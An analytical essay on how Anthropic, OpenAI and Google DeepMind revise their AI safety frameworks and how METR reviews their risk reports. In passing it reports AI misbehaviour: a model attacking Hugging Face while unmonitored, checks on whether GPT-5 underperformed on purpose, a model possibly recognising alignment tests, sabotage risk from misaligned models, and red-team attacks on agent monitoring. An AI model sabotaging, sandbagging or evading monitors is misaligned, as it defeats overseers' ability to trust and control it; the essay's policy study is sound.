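*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenAI's framework using a method from the study of everyday objects. The method identifies affordances, which are the things an object makes possible for a particular person, as a chair affords sitting. For each sentence in the framework, the researchers asked whether it allows, encourages, requests, demands, discourages or refuses an action, and for whom.

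The paper concludes that OpenAI's framework requests evaluations of a few risks but does not demand any evaluations. It counts something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and argues that a framework is materially "nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard, no company could write a demand, however firm the wording. Anthropic's fixed schedule for risk reports and xAI's optional shutdown would both fall short. The paper's main finding therefore does little to distinguish OpenAI from other developers.

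Their second finding, that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "Medium" dangerous abilities, goes too far. OpenAI permitted such releases when it dropped the Medium label from its framework, saying the label had played no part in its decisions. The change still matters because a model like o1, which OpenAI released after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risks, would trigger no safeguards under the 2025 text.

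The method works best for showing who holds power. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and provides the resources for its work. Management can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no ability to "filibuster". With these facts alone, Coggins and colleagues show that the group has little independence. They add that the chief executive helps lead the board committee that oversees him, but their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's first members, which may be out of date.

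### Whether precise promises made early are wrong ones

Developers have a serious answer to complaints about vagueness, which is that the science is young and an exact promise made today will probably turn out to be a mistake. A company that keeps such a promise, they argue, will waste effort or protect against the wrong thing.

The changelog of Anthropic's policy describes three early commitments that the company later changed. Anthropic first promised comprehensive tests every three months, but lengthened the interval to six months after finding that the schedule pushed its teams to test often instead of well. It also made a certain level of ability to replicate and operate autonomously an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, then decided that this level didn't call for them. Another rule set the computing power for drawing out a model's abilities during tests at 1%, and Anthropic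 replaced it because such specifics can become outdated as research advances.

These accounts come from Anthropic, which benefits from looser rules, so the direction of its corrections matters. If the early numbers were simply guesses, some would probably have been too lax, yet the changelog records no case in which Anthropic replaced an early number with a stricter one. The company did add thresholds and new kinds of report, so the policy as a whole did not only get looser. The pattern could also be innocent, since a careful company might deliberately start with strict placeholders and relax them as it learns. Anthropic says it chose the trigger for autonomous replication partly to have *some* threshold while it got a better sense of the threats. The record fits both that explanation and a preference for less demanding rules, and Anthropic's own changelog is not enough to determine which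 mattered more.

The argument also covers only some promises. A company can be wrong about how often to test or which controls will stop a spy, because those depend on facts that nobody has yet. But it can decide without better science who can stop a release, how soon it will disclose a breach, and whether outside evaluators may publish their findings without interference. All twelve companies scored zero on that last point in SaferAI's study. Anthropic evidently agrees in part, since it has made its safeguards more flexible but keeps exact numbers for its procedures. It issues risk reports at set intervals, and at least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version.

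A company also has to change the text to get out of a precise promise, even a mistaken one, so outsiders can compare the two versions and ask why. If it had promised only to act "as appropriate", it could change course without revising the text.

Developers could keep much of this advantage and still be able to correct mistakes by stating an exact default and what they must do before departing from it. For example, a company might promise to test every three months unless it first publishes a reason for waiting longer. Anthropic's promise to report changes in its safeguards comes close to this, but the company generally discloses them in its next risk report, which may be months after the change.

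## How frameworks are drafted, approved and revised

A developer that no longer wants to keep a precise promise has to rewrite it, so it matters a great deal who can revise the framework and how. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives whose work the framework restricts also have the most say over its wording.

### Who holds which powers

The table gives the main powers under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

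| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Propose changes to the framework | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and recommends |
| Approve changes | Board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Management |
| Settle unclear wording | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, on whether the framework covers a model |
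| Decide whether a model is safe enough | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, after hearing the group |
| Oversee | Board and trust, which receive every risk report | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer an unusually broad job. The officer helps write the rules, approves the development and release of models under them, receives complaints of violations, and decides how to interpret the rules. For example, if someone asks whether a forecast can cross the AI-research threshold, the officer has the authority to interpret the word "expect". The officer also checks major contracts against the policy and oversees the resources for implementing it.

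Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. This made him responsible for restraining research that he also helped lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, proposes amendments to the framework and sits on the board that votes on them. He also shares the final decision on each model's risks.

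Combining these jobs makes some sense, because the people who understand a new model best are usually those who built it, and an officer without standing among the researchers might find it hard to stop them. Anthropic also limits the overlap a little by requiring that a complaint about the officer reach at least one board member. But the trust, the body furthest from the company's daily business, can't veto amendments. It only has a right to be consulted on them, though it can elect members of the board that approves them.

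OpenAI's management has even more control because it decides on changes to the framework, as it does on models, after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The board can reverse management's decision. OpenAI has a separate procedure for its legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to it, and OpenAI assesses the document at least once a year.

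It is less clear who does the daily work behind OpenAI's framework. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Google DeepMind divides its decisions among committees. The February 2025 version of its framework lists three (its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council) as examples of bodies that might approve the response when a model reaches an alert level. An outsider can't tell from this wording which committee makes the final decision.

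### What developers borrowed

Developers drew on outside work when writing these documents. Anthropic credited the team that became METR, and OpenAI acknowledges in its compliance document that its approach draws on METR's proposal. OpenAI also lists general standards for managing AI risk, including one from NIST, the American standards agency.

The companies copy one another as well. OpenAI asks whether a harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, a test Meta had published two months earlier. CNA saw similarities to Anthropic's constitution in OpenAI's latest Model Spec.

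The Seoul commitments and developers' frameworks influenced each other. Some signatories wrote frameworks to meet the commitments, while others already had one. In a progress update before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) cited its Preparedness Framework under its Bletchley and Seoul commitments, although the framework predated the Seoul summit by five months.

Borrowing a method saves a small company from inventing its own. But when several companies adopt the same untested idea from one source, it can look like an established standard.

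### Four kinds of revision

Suppose a company has promised to test its best model every three months. It can clarify the promise by stating whether the three months run from the start or the end of the previous test. It can tighten the promise to two months or loosen it to six. Or it can change the type of commitment, for example by promising instead to publish a report on how often it tests. After that last change, the company could stop testing every three months without breaking its promise.

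Companies often call their revisions clarifications. A reader can test this by looking for a case that the old and new wording treat differently. If the company had to act in that case before and doesn't now, it has loosened the rule, even if the new wording is clearer and the company only meant to tidy up. Most new versions contain several kinds of revision, so it is more useful to classify the individual changes than the versions.

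### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic keeps a public history of its policy, which listed nine versions on 13 November 2026, the latest being 3.4. The table sorts the versions by the effect of their main changes, which sometimes differs from how Anthropic described them.

| Version | In force from | Kind of revision | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version | Safety levels and the promise to pause |
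| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Mostly loosening | Fixed tests and the sixfold buffer go; a threshold for AI research comes in |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Tightening and loosening | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; Anthropic no longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Loosening | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Change of type | Plans, recommendations and risk reports replace the promise to pause |
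| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Mostly clarifying | AI-research threshold reworded; Anthropic states that it may still pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Tightening | The trust gains powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Mixed | Threshold for novel weapons reworded; rules on reporting individual models change |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Mostly loosening | AI-research threshold narrowed; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

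Before issuing version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its first year and found four ways it had not met the policy's exact requirements. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced its placeholder tests for autonomy without amending the policy, although the text arguably required an amendment. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one field, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

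Anthropic disclosed all four cases itself and judged that the risk had been minimal. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the rules by doubling the interval between tests, removing the ambiguity about replacing tests, and dropping the buffer. Anthropic would not have rewritten its policy just to excuse a three-day delay, but dropping the buffer did reduce its safety margin.

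Two other losses are easy to miss. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compares the first two versions and describes a change that Anthropic's changelog doesn't list. Version 1.0 dealt with "containment", which covered a model copying itself out of the company's systems as well as people stealing the weights. Version 2.0 dealt only with security. (The article adds that the wider aim had hardly applied at ASL-3 anyway.)

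Version 2.1 also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic developed models at the level below. Anthropic argued that thresholds don't naturally come in levels, which is reasonable, but the old commitment made the company plan one step ahead. Anthropic recorded the removal only in the changelog. On its website, it presented the version as minor updates and mentioned a new promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

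#### The insider footnote of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service, from the threats it covered. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days after the change took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

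Anthropic called this a minor revision and argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they hardly affected the risk. The argument may be sound, but it wasn't new. Anthropic had already specified in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and when it explained the revision in May, it cited nothing it had learned since. The obvious change in those seven months was that Anthropic would soon have to meet the standard.

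It also didn't say whether it could have met the old wording. If it could, saying so would have removed most of the suspicion, because the change would have made no practical difference to the release. If it couldn't, the new footnote let it release Opus 4 without a delay and without breaking its policy.

### The promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This commitment developed from the original promise to pause. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 dropped it and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

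Anthropic feared that keeping its promise and pausing alone would leave the field to less careful rivals and make the world less safe. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", but had become convinced that the situation was likely enough to prepare for.

Part of the old promise survives in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead with a model past the AI-research threshold. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
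- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

These situations leave out the most likely one, in which several developers are close together and at least one can't show that its models are safe. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. A single careless rival is enough to suspend the second duty, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

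#### Reactions to the change

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who led the rewrite, defended the new version in a personal post on the day it appeared. He had been a prominent advocate of if-then commitments before joining the company. Karnofsky wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that the company was responsible for the widespread impression that its commitments were binding. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work, and he had higher hopes for the new roadmaps, risk reports and outside reviews.

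Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise, since breaking it without warning would have been worse. But he still thinks Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on, and he argues that this makes it harder to build trust in Anthropic and in any future agreement among developers and governments.

Karnofsky is right about the text, because from October 2024 a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz is more persuasive about how Anthropic presented the policy. In 2023 the company described the pause as perhaps its most notable promise, and later versions still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy. A legislator or job candidate who read the first page but not the footnotes had good reason to believe that commitment.

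The promise to pause was also most valuable when rivals were not pausing, which is the situation Anthropic cites for dropping it. A company hardly needs to bind itself to pause when its rivals are pausing too. If Anthropic's argument about rivals is correct, making the promise unconditional in 2023 was a mistake. In that case, the new text is more honest than the old one, though it gives outsiders less to rely on.

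Anthropic has since delayed the pre-training of new frontier models (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) by six weeks, and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026), which cited TechCrunch. The company had no stated obligation to do this, so the delay shows that it will sometimes accept a setback voluntarily. But the company decides when a voluntary pause ends, whereas under the old policy a pause was supposed to last until the safeguards were good enough.

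### The revisions that followed

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified two passages that readers had found unclear. One was the AI-research threshold, which version 3.0 had described as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That could have meant doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic chose progress. It wrote on its website that this didn't significantly change the substance, although it acknowledged "some substantive changes" in its changelog. Readers who had taken the threshold to mean productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach it sooner.

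The second clarification was that Anthropic may pause even when its policy doesn't require it to. As the company said, this was already true, and the clarification added no duty. It may still have some effect inside the company, because an employee arguing for a pause can cite the statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" one.

Version 3.2 strengthened outside checks. External reviewers must now have the trust's approval, whereas previously the trust was only consulted on the choice. The trust can also ask for a review when the policy doesn't require one, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

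The next version changed the threshold for novel weapons in two opposing ways. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current threshold is stricter in one respect, because it counts damage only as bad as that of COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is much harder than helping significantly. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it worries about. Judging whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach overall would require knowing which models Anthropic was assessing at the time and how they fared under each wording.

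Anthropic's policy also loosened between versions 3.1 and 3.4. In April, Anthropic had to report on an internal model if it posed significant new risks under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July, it had to report only if those risks involved misalignment or automated research. The change probably came with version 3.3, for which Anthropic wrote in its changelog only that it "refines" its approach to updates on individual models. The change may be reasonable, since staff are less likely than strangers to build a weapon, but Anthropic doesn't give a reason in the changelog.

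Anthropic explained its changes more fully in version 3.4. It stopped giving the complete risk report to every employee with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 of them instead. The company was growing, and it argued that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The policy relies on employees who read the complete report to object if the public version hides too much, so the change also reduced the number of people who can do this. In two smaller changes, version 3.4 allows a risk report to describe the situation up to 30 days before publication and requires Anthropic to disclose where it has removed material, which it was already doing.

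That version also narrowed the AI-research threshold so that AI which merely offsets a slowdown in progress doesn't count. Four months later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold anyway, so if the company made the change to avoid that conclusion, it didn't work.

### OpenAI's two revisions

OpenAI revises its framework rarely and in large steps. In April 2025 it loosened the framework by tracking fewer risks and dropping the lower risk labels, but also tightened it by giving more attention to misaligned models inside the company.

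Another change mostly clarified how OpenAI assesses models. Under the 2023 framework, it rated each model before and after safeguards, and could release it only if the second rating was Medium or lower. Since 2025 it has rated what the model can do and judged separately whether the safeguards are sufficient. Both systems allow the release of a model with High ability if its safeguards work well enough, but the new one makes it easier to see whether OpenAI is relying on the model's limited abilities or on strong safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises this clearer structure but complains that OpenAI rarely specifies how confident it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

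OpenAI published the revision on 15 April 2025 and released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, the next day under the new rules. Anthropic's revision a month later came just as close to a release. OpenAI probably benefited less than Anthropic, because its old rules already allowed it to release models rated Medium. The revision mainly spared OpenAI from having to rate the new models for persuasion.

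#### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the revision to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI used the word "evolve", while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called it a rewrite.

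OpenAI changed its safety practices before it revised its written framework. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and wasn't monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Within weeks OpenAI extended its monitoring and containment, and it kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met the new standard. All of these changes made its safeguards stricter, and OpenAI adopted them even though they somewhat hindered its research.

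OpenAI seems not to have published the revised framework by the end of November. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* judged the model against the existing thresholds. On 28 September, in its proposal for safety cases in training, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its post of 18 November describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. Many of the new rules exist only in such posts.

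It makes sense to respond to an emergency before writing the rules, since a rushed framework might have fitted the July incident and little else. But OpenAI can abandon a practice described only in a post without amending the framework, so the Safety Advisory Group would have no amendment to review. OpenAI is also rewriting its rules while it has a model at the Critical level, the first to which its strictest requirements apply. The visible changes so far have made OpenAI's work harder, but it is not yet clear whether the new rules for models like Astra will do the same.

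### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind has mostly added to its framework. In February 2025 it introduced recommended security levels for its thresholds, a more consistent procedure for safeguards on release, and a first approach to models that deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and said more about misaligned models and large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research.

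In the February version, Google DeepMind also changed some of its commitments into recommendations for the industry as a whole and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and attracted far more criticism, probably because it had promised more to begin with. Google DeepMind had called its first version exploratory, so readers had less reason to object when it qualified its plans.

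If critics notice only the promises that companies withdraw, developers have an incentive to write vaguely from the start, because a company that never makes a firm promise can't be accused of dropping one. Comparing each framework with competitors' current frameworks, as well as with its own earlier versions, reduces that incentive.

### Telling learning from backsliding

When a company loosens a rule, outsiders can learn more from how it made the change than from the change itself or the company's explanation. Some early rules were badly designed, so loosening one doesn't prove bad faith. A good explanation doesn't prove that the company has learned something, because it would want to offer one whether or not it had.

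Advance notice of a change would allow time for objections. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, which it can do without giving advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement came months before the change but did not include a draft to comment on. A waiting period would be a mistake for urgent new safeguards, but a company could adopt stricter rules immediately and wait, say, 60 days before relaxing any.

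A published comparison saves readers from finding the changes themselves. Anthropic provides marked-up copies for five of its eight revisions, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites. A marked-up copy of version 3.0 would have been almost unreadable, and Anthropic published a separate explanation of its thinking. A more useful comparison for a rewrite would list every old commitment as kept, changed or dropped. Under that format, Anthropic would have had to list the chemical and biological risks it removed from its rule on internal models.

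Reasons for a revision are more convincing when they refer to something that happened. Anthropic could point to rushed tests when it lengthened the interval between tests, and OpenAI could point to Hugging Face when it extended its monitoring. By contrast, Anthropic explained the insider footnote with an argument it could have made the previous autumn. A prediction can still be a legitimate reason, as with the pause, but the company should then say what evidence would make it restore the old rule.

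Outsiders have the most trouble checking whether a pending decision benefits from a change to the framework, because companies don't usually announce which models they are testing. A developer could solve this by applying the old rules to every model already in testing when a looser version takes effect. Under that rule, Anthropic could have changed its view of insiders in May 2025 but would still have had to show that Opus 4 met the earlier standard.

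## How outside reviewers affect frameworks

Anyone can compare versions of a published framework, but companies keep most of the tests, records and drafts behind their decisions confidential. In an external review, a company lets selected outsiders see some of that material. These reviews take several forms, and some give the reviewer far more information than others.

### Five kinds of external review

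Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help people make biological weapons. An adviser could tell the company that its threshold is badly worded. A tester could try to get dangerous help out of the model. A critic could judge whether the evidence in the company's risk assessment supports its conclusion. A compliance reviewer could check whether the company ran the promised tests on time. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months, could look into all of this and might notice problems that nobody had asked about.

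The table draws mainly on the rules in Anthropic's policy and on the practice of METR, which takes no payment from the companies it reviews.

| Kind of review | What the reviewer sees | Who chooses and who pays | What the reviewer may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on the text | Whatever drafts and plans the company shares | The company chooses; some advisers work unpaid | Depends on the agreement |
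| Testing a model | The model, often before release, and sometimes its written reasoning | The company chooses private testers; METR works unpaid | Ranges from nothing without permission to a public summary |
| Critique of the risk assessment | The company's risk report with few or no redactions, and some supporting material | Anthropic chooses, with its trust's approval; METR works unpaid | Anything except confidential information |
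| Compliance review | Anthropic's policy doesn't specify | Anthropic commissions the review and presumably pays | Anthropic doesn't promise publication |
| Embedded evaluation | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Anthropic invites the evaluator; METR works unpaid | Its own reports without prior approval, minus limited redactions |

None of these reviewers can stop a release, though a company may hold a model back after a bad result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and a critical review doesn't oblige them to change their decision.

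Advice is the hardest kind of outside influence to trace, because the company's text usually doesn't show which suggestions came from the adviser. In October 2025, however, METR published its recommendations, along with OpenAI's follow-up, on OpenAI's safety experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download.

Testers see the model itself, but they may need the company's help to interpret the results. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used another AI to read the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. These answers help only if they are true, and METR had limited means of checking them.

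Testers can also examine a company's safeguards. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses. This is probably the most practical kind of review, since a company can fix a weakness in its monitoring without agreeing with the reviewer about how dangerous its models are.

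Compliance reviews answer a narrower question. Anthropic's yearly reviewer can establish things the public can't, such as when the company made the determination that starts its 30-day deadline for reporting on a riskier internal model. But a risk report that came out on time, reached the right number of employees and drew the wrong conclusion would pass. Anthropic has conflict-of-interest rules for people who review its risk reports, and doesn't explicitly apply them to its compliance reviewer. (Audits that a statute requires are a separate matter, which belongs to the next section.)

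### Anthropic's rule for reviewing risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic judges to be past the AI-research threshold) and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. A redaction is significant if readers of the public version alone can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions.

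The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets the second condition, so the executives can't block that finding on their own. The policy doesn't give the trust a similar say on whether a model is highly capable.

The rule rests on the sensible idea that a reviewer should check a report's conclusion when the public can't see the evidence needed to check it. But Anthropic can heavily redact a report on a model just below the threshold without having to submit it to anyone. The trust can close this gap by requesting a public or private review of all or part of any risk report. It hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report when thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, urged it to do so at least next time.

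Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Several reviewers can divide a report between them as long as at least one of them reads each section. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not just because the material is sensitive. The reviewers comment on the evidence and reasoning, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions, including whether any of the missing passages matter to their disagreements with Anthropic. They may not disclose confidential information such as a model's design, cost or size, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

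Anthropic's timetable makes it hard for an external review to change a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and any plans that depend on it, then send it to the board and the trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have decided, often about models that customers are already using. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider the report, and that it may make this a requirement. It also usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on drafts. That feedback could reach the executives before they decide, but Anthropic does not have to publish it.

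### Review at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI relies more on testing. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it promised to work with outside evaluators if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and such testing was available and feasible. METR's list of its work up to early November 2026 includes tests of OpenAI's models, advice on the company's methods and the exercise on its monitoring, but no critique of an OpenAI risk assessment like the ones METR has written for Anthropic.

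Google appears on that list even less. It worked with METR mainly through the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR's pilot study of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also took part. METR tested the companies' internal models and wrote each company a private report. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

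METR is only one reviewer, and both companies may do more with others. But a METR-style critique requires the company to write down its overall case that a model is safe enough and let an outsider publish objections. Anthropic has done this repeatedly since 2025.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that misaligned actions by the company's models were very unlikely to contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, though the risk was "not fully negligible". The company published the report with an internal review and with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, which had seen both redacted and unredacted drafts for its review, warned at the time that its methods wouldn't hold up against a developer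 trying to game the review.

The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February 2026 and then another that it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the later version, found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model might have recognised some alignment tests as tests and that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour.

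METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. Anthropic was therefore revising its assessment during METR's review, although it isn't clear how many of the changes METR requested.

METR was more critical of the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR wasn't necessarily saying that the risk was high. But a risk report is supposed to give outsiders reasons to believe the company, and METR, which had seen extra non-public material, didn't think this one did.

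METR wrote two versions of that review because Anthropic planned to change the public report. In the updated version, METR accounts for the expected changes and still finds the conclusion inadequately supported. METR (2026) recommends reading the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is good practice, since otherwise a company could fix the worst problems in private and the public would never learn how weak the first attempt was.

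METR published this criticism on 8 May, more than two months after the report's date, and Anthropic's policy did not require the company to restrict a model in response.

#### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its rating for automated research remained "low", but Anthropic sounded less sure of it, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests. METR had described the February report as arguing for "very low", so Anthropic may have changed the automated research rating between the two reports. Both assessments became less reassuring after METR's reviews, but the models had also improved a great deal, which could explain the changes just as well.

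Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. METR's published reviews of the earlier reports had covered sabotage and automated research, so even if those reviews were good, they provided little evidence about safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

On 20 October METR published its review of the August section on misalignment. According to thezvi's summary, METR questions Anthropic's method but agrees that the risk is low. This should worry Anthropic, because a weak method can give the right answer while models are too limited to do much damage, then give the same answer for a later model when it's no longer right.

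METR published its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

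Anthropic's sentence was literally correct if the best estimate was 1.97. But it made the estimate seem comfortably far from the figure that matters most for the company's AI-research threshold, and it left out the company's own doubts. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an AP report carried by ETV Bharat, quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

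Anthropic's rule wouldn't have required the review that uncovered this, however much the company redacted, because it hadn't concluded that any model in the report was highly capable. A company is most likely to understate a model's abilities when the model is close to a threshold, but the rule requires review only after the company decides the model has passed it.

### METR's report on the pace of research

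On the same day, METR also published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This time METR made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why, instead of checking a document the company had written.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They also had results for three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer.

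Outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

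The result depends a good deal on the method. METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR's staff didn't entirely agree with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

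Access to unreleased models let METR correct a figure that Anthropic had published. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models that weren't public.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for a majority of it, perhaps 80%. If the pace has exactly doubled, then on the simplest reading AI's help adds 0.8 times the original pace, and Anthropic would be moving 1.2 times as fast as before without it.

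In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported much larger gains. They estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave the polls very little weight because people had answered quickly and because an individual researcher's speedup is not the same as the company's.

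METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would take effect within 12 months. But it changed its mind several times during the work and isn't confident in the conclusion.

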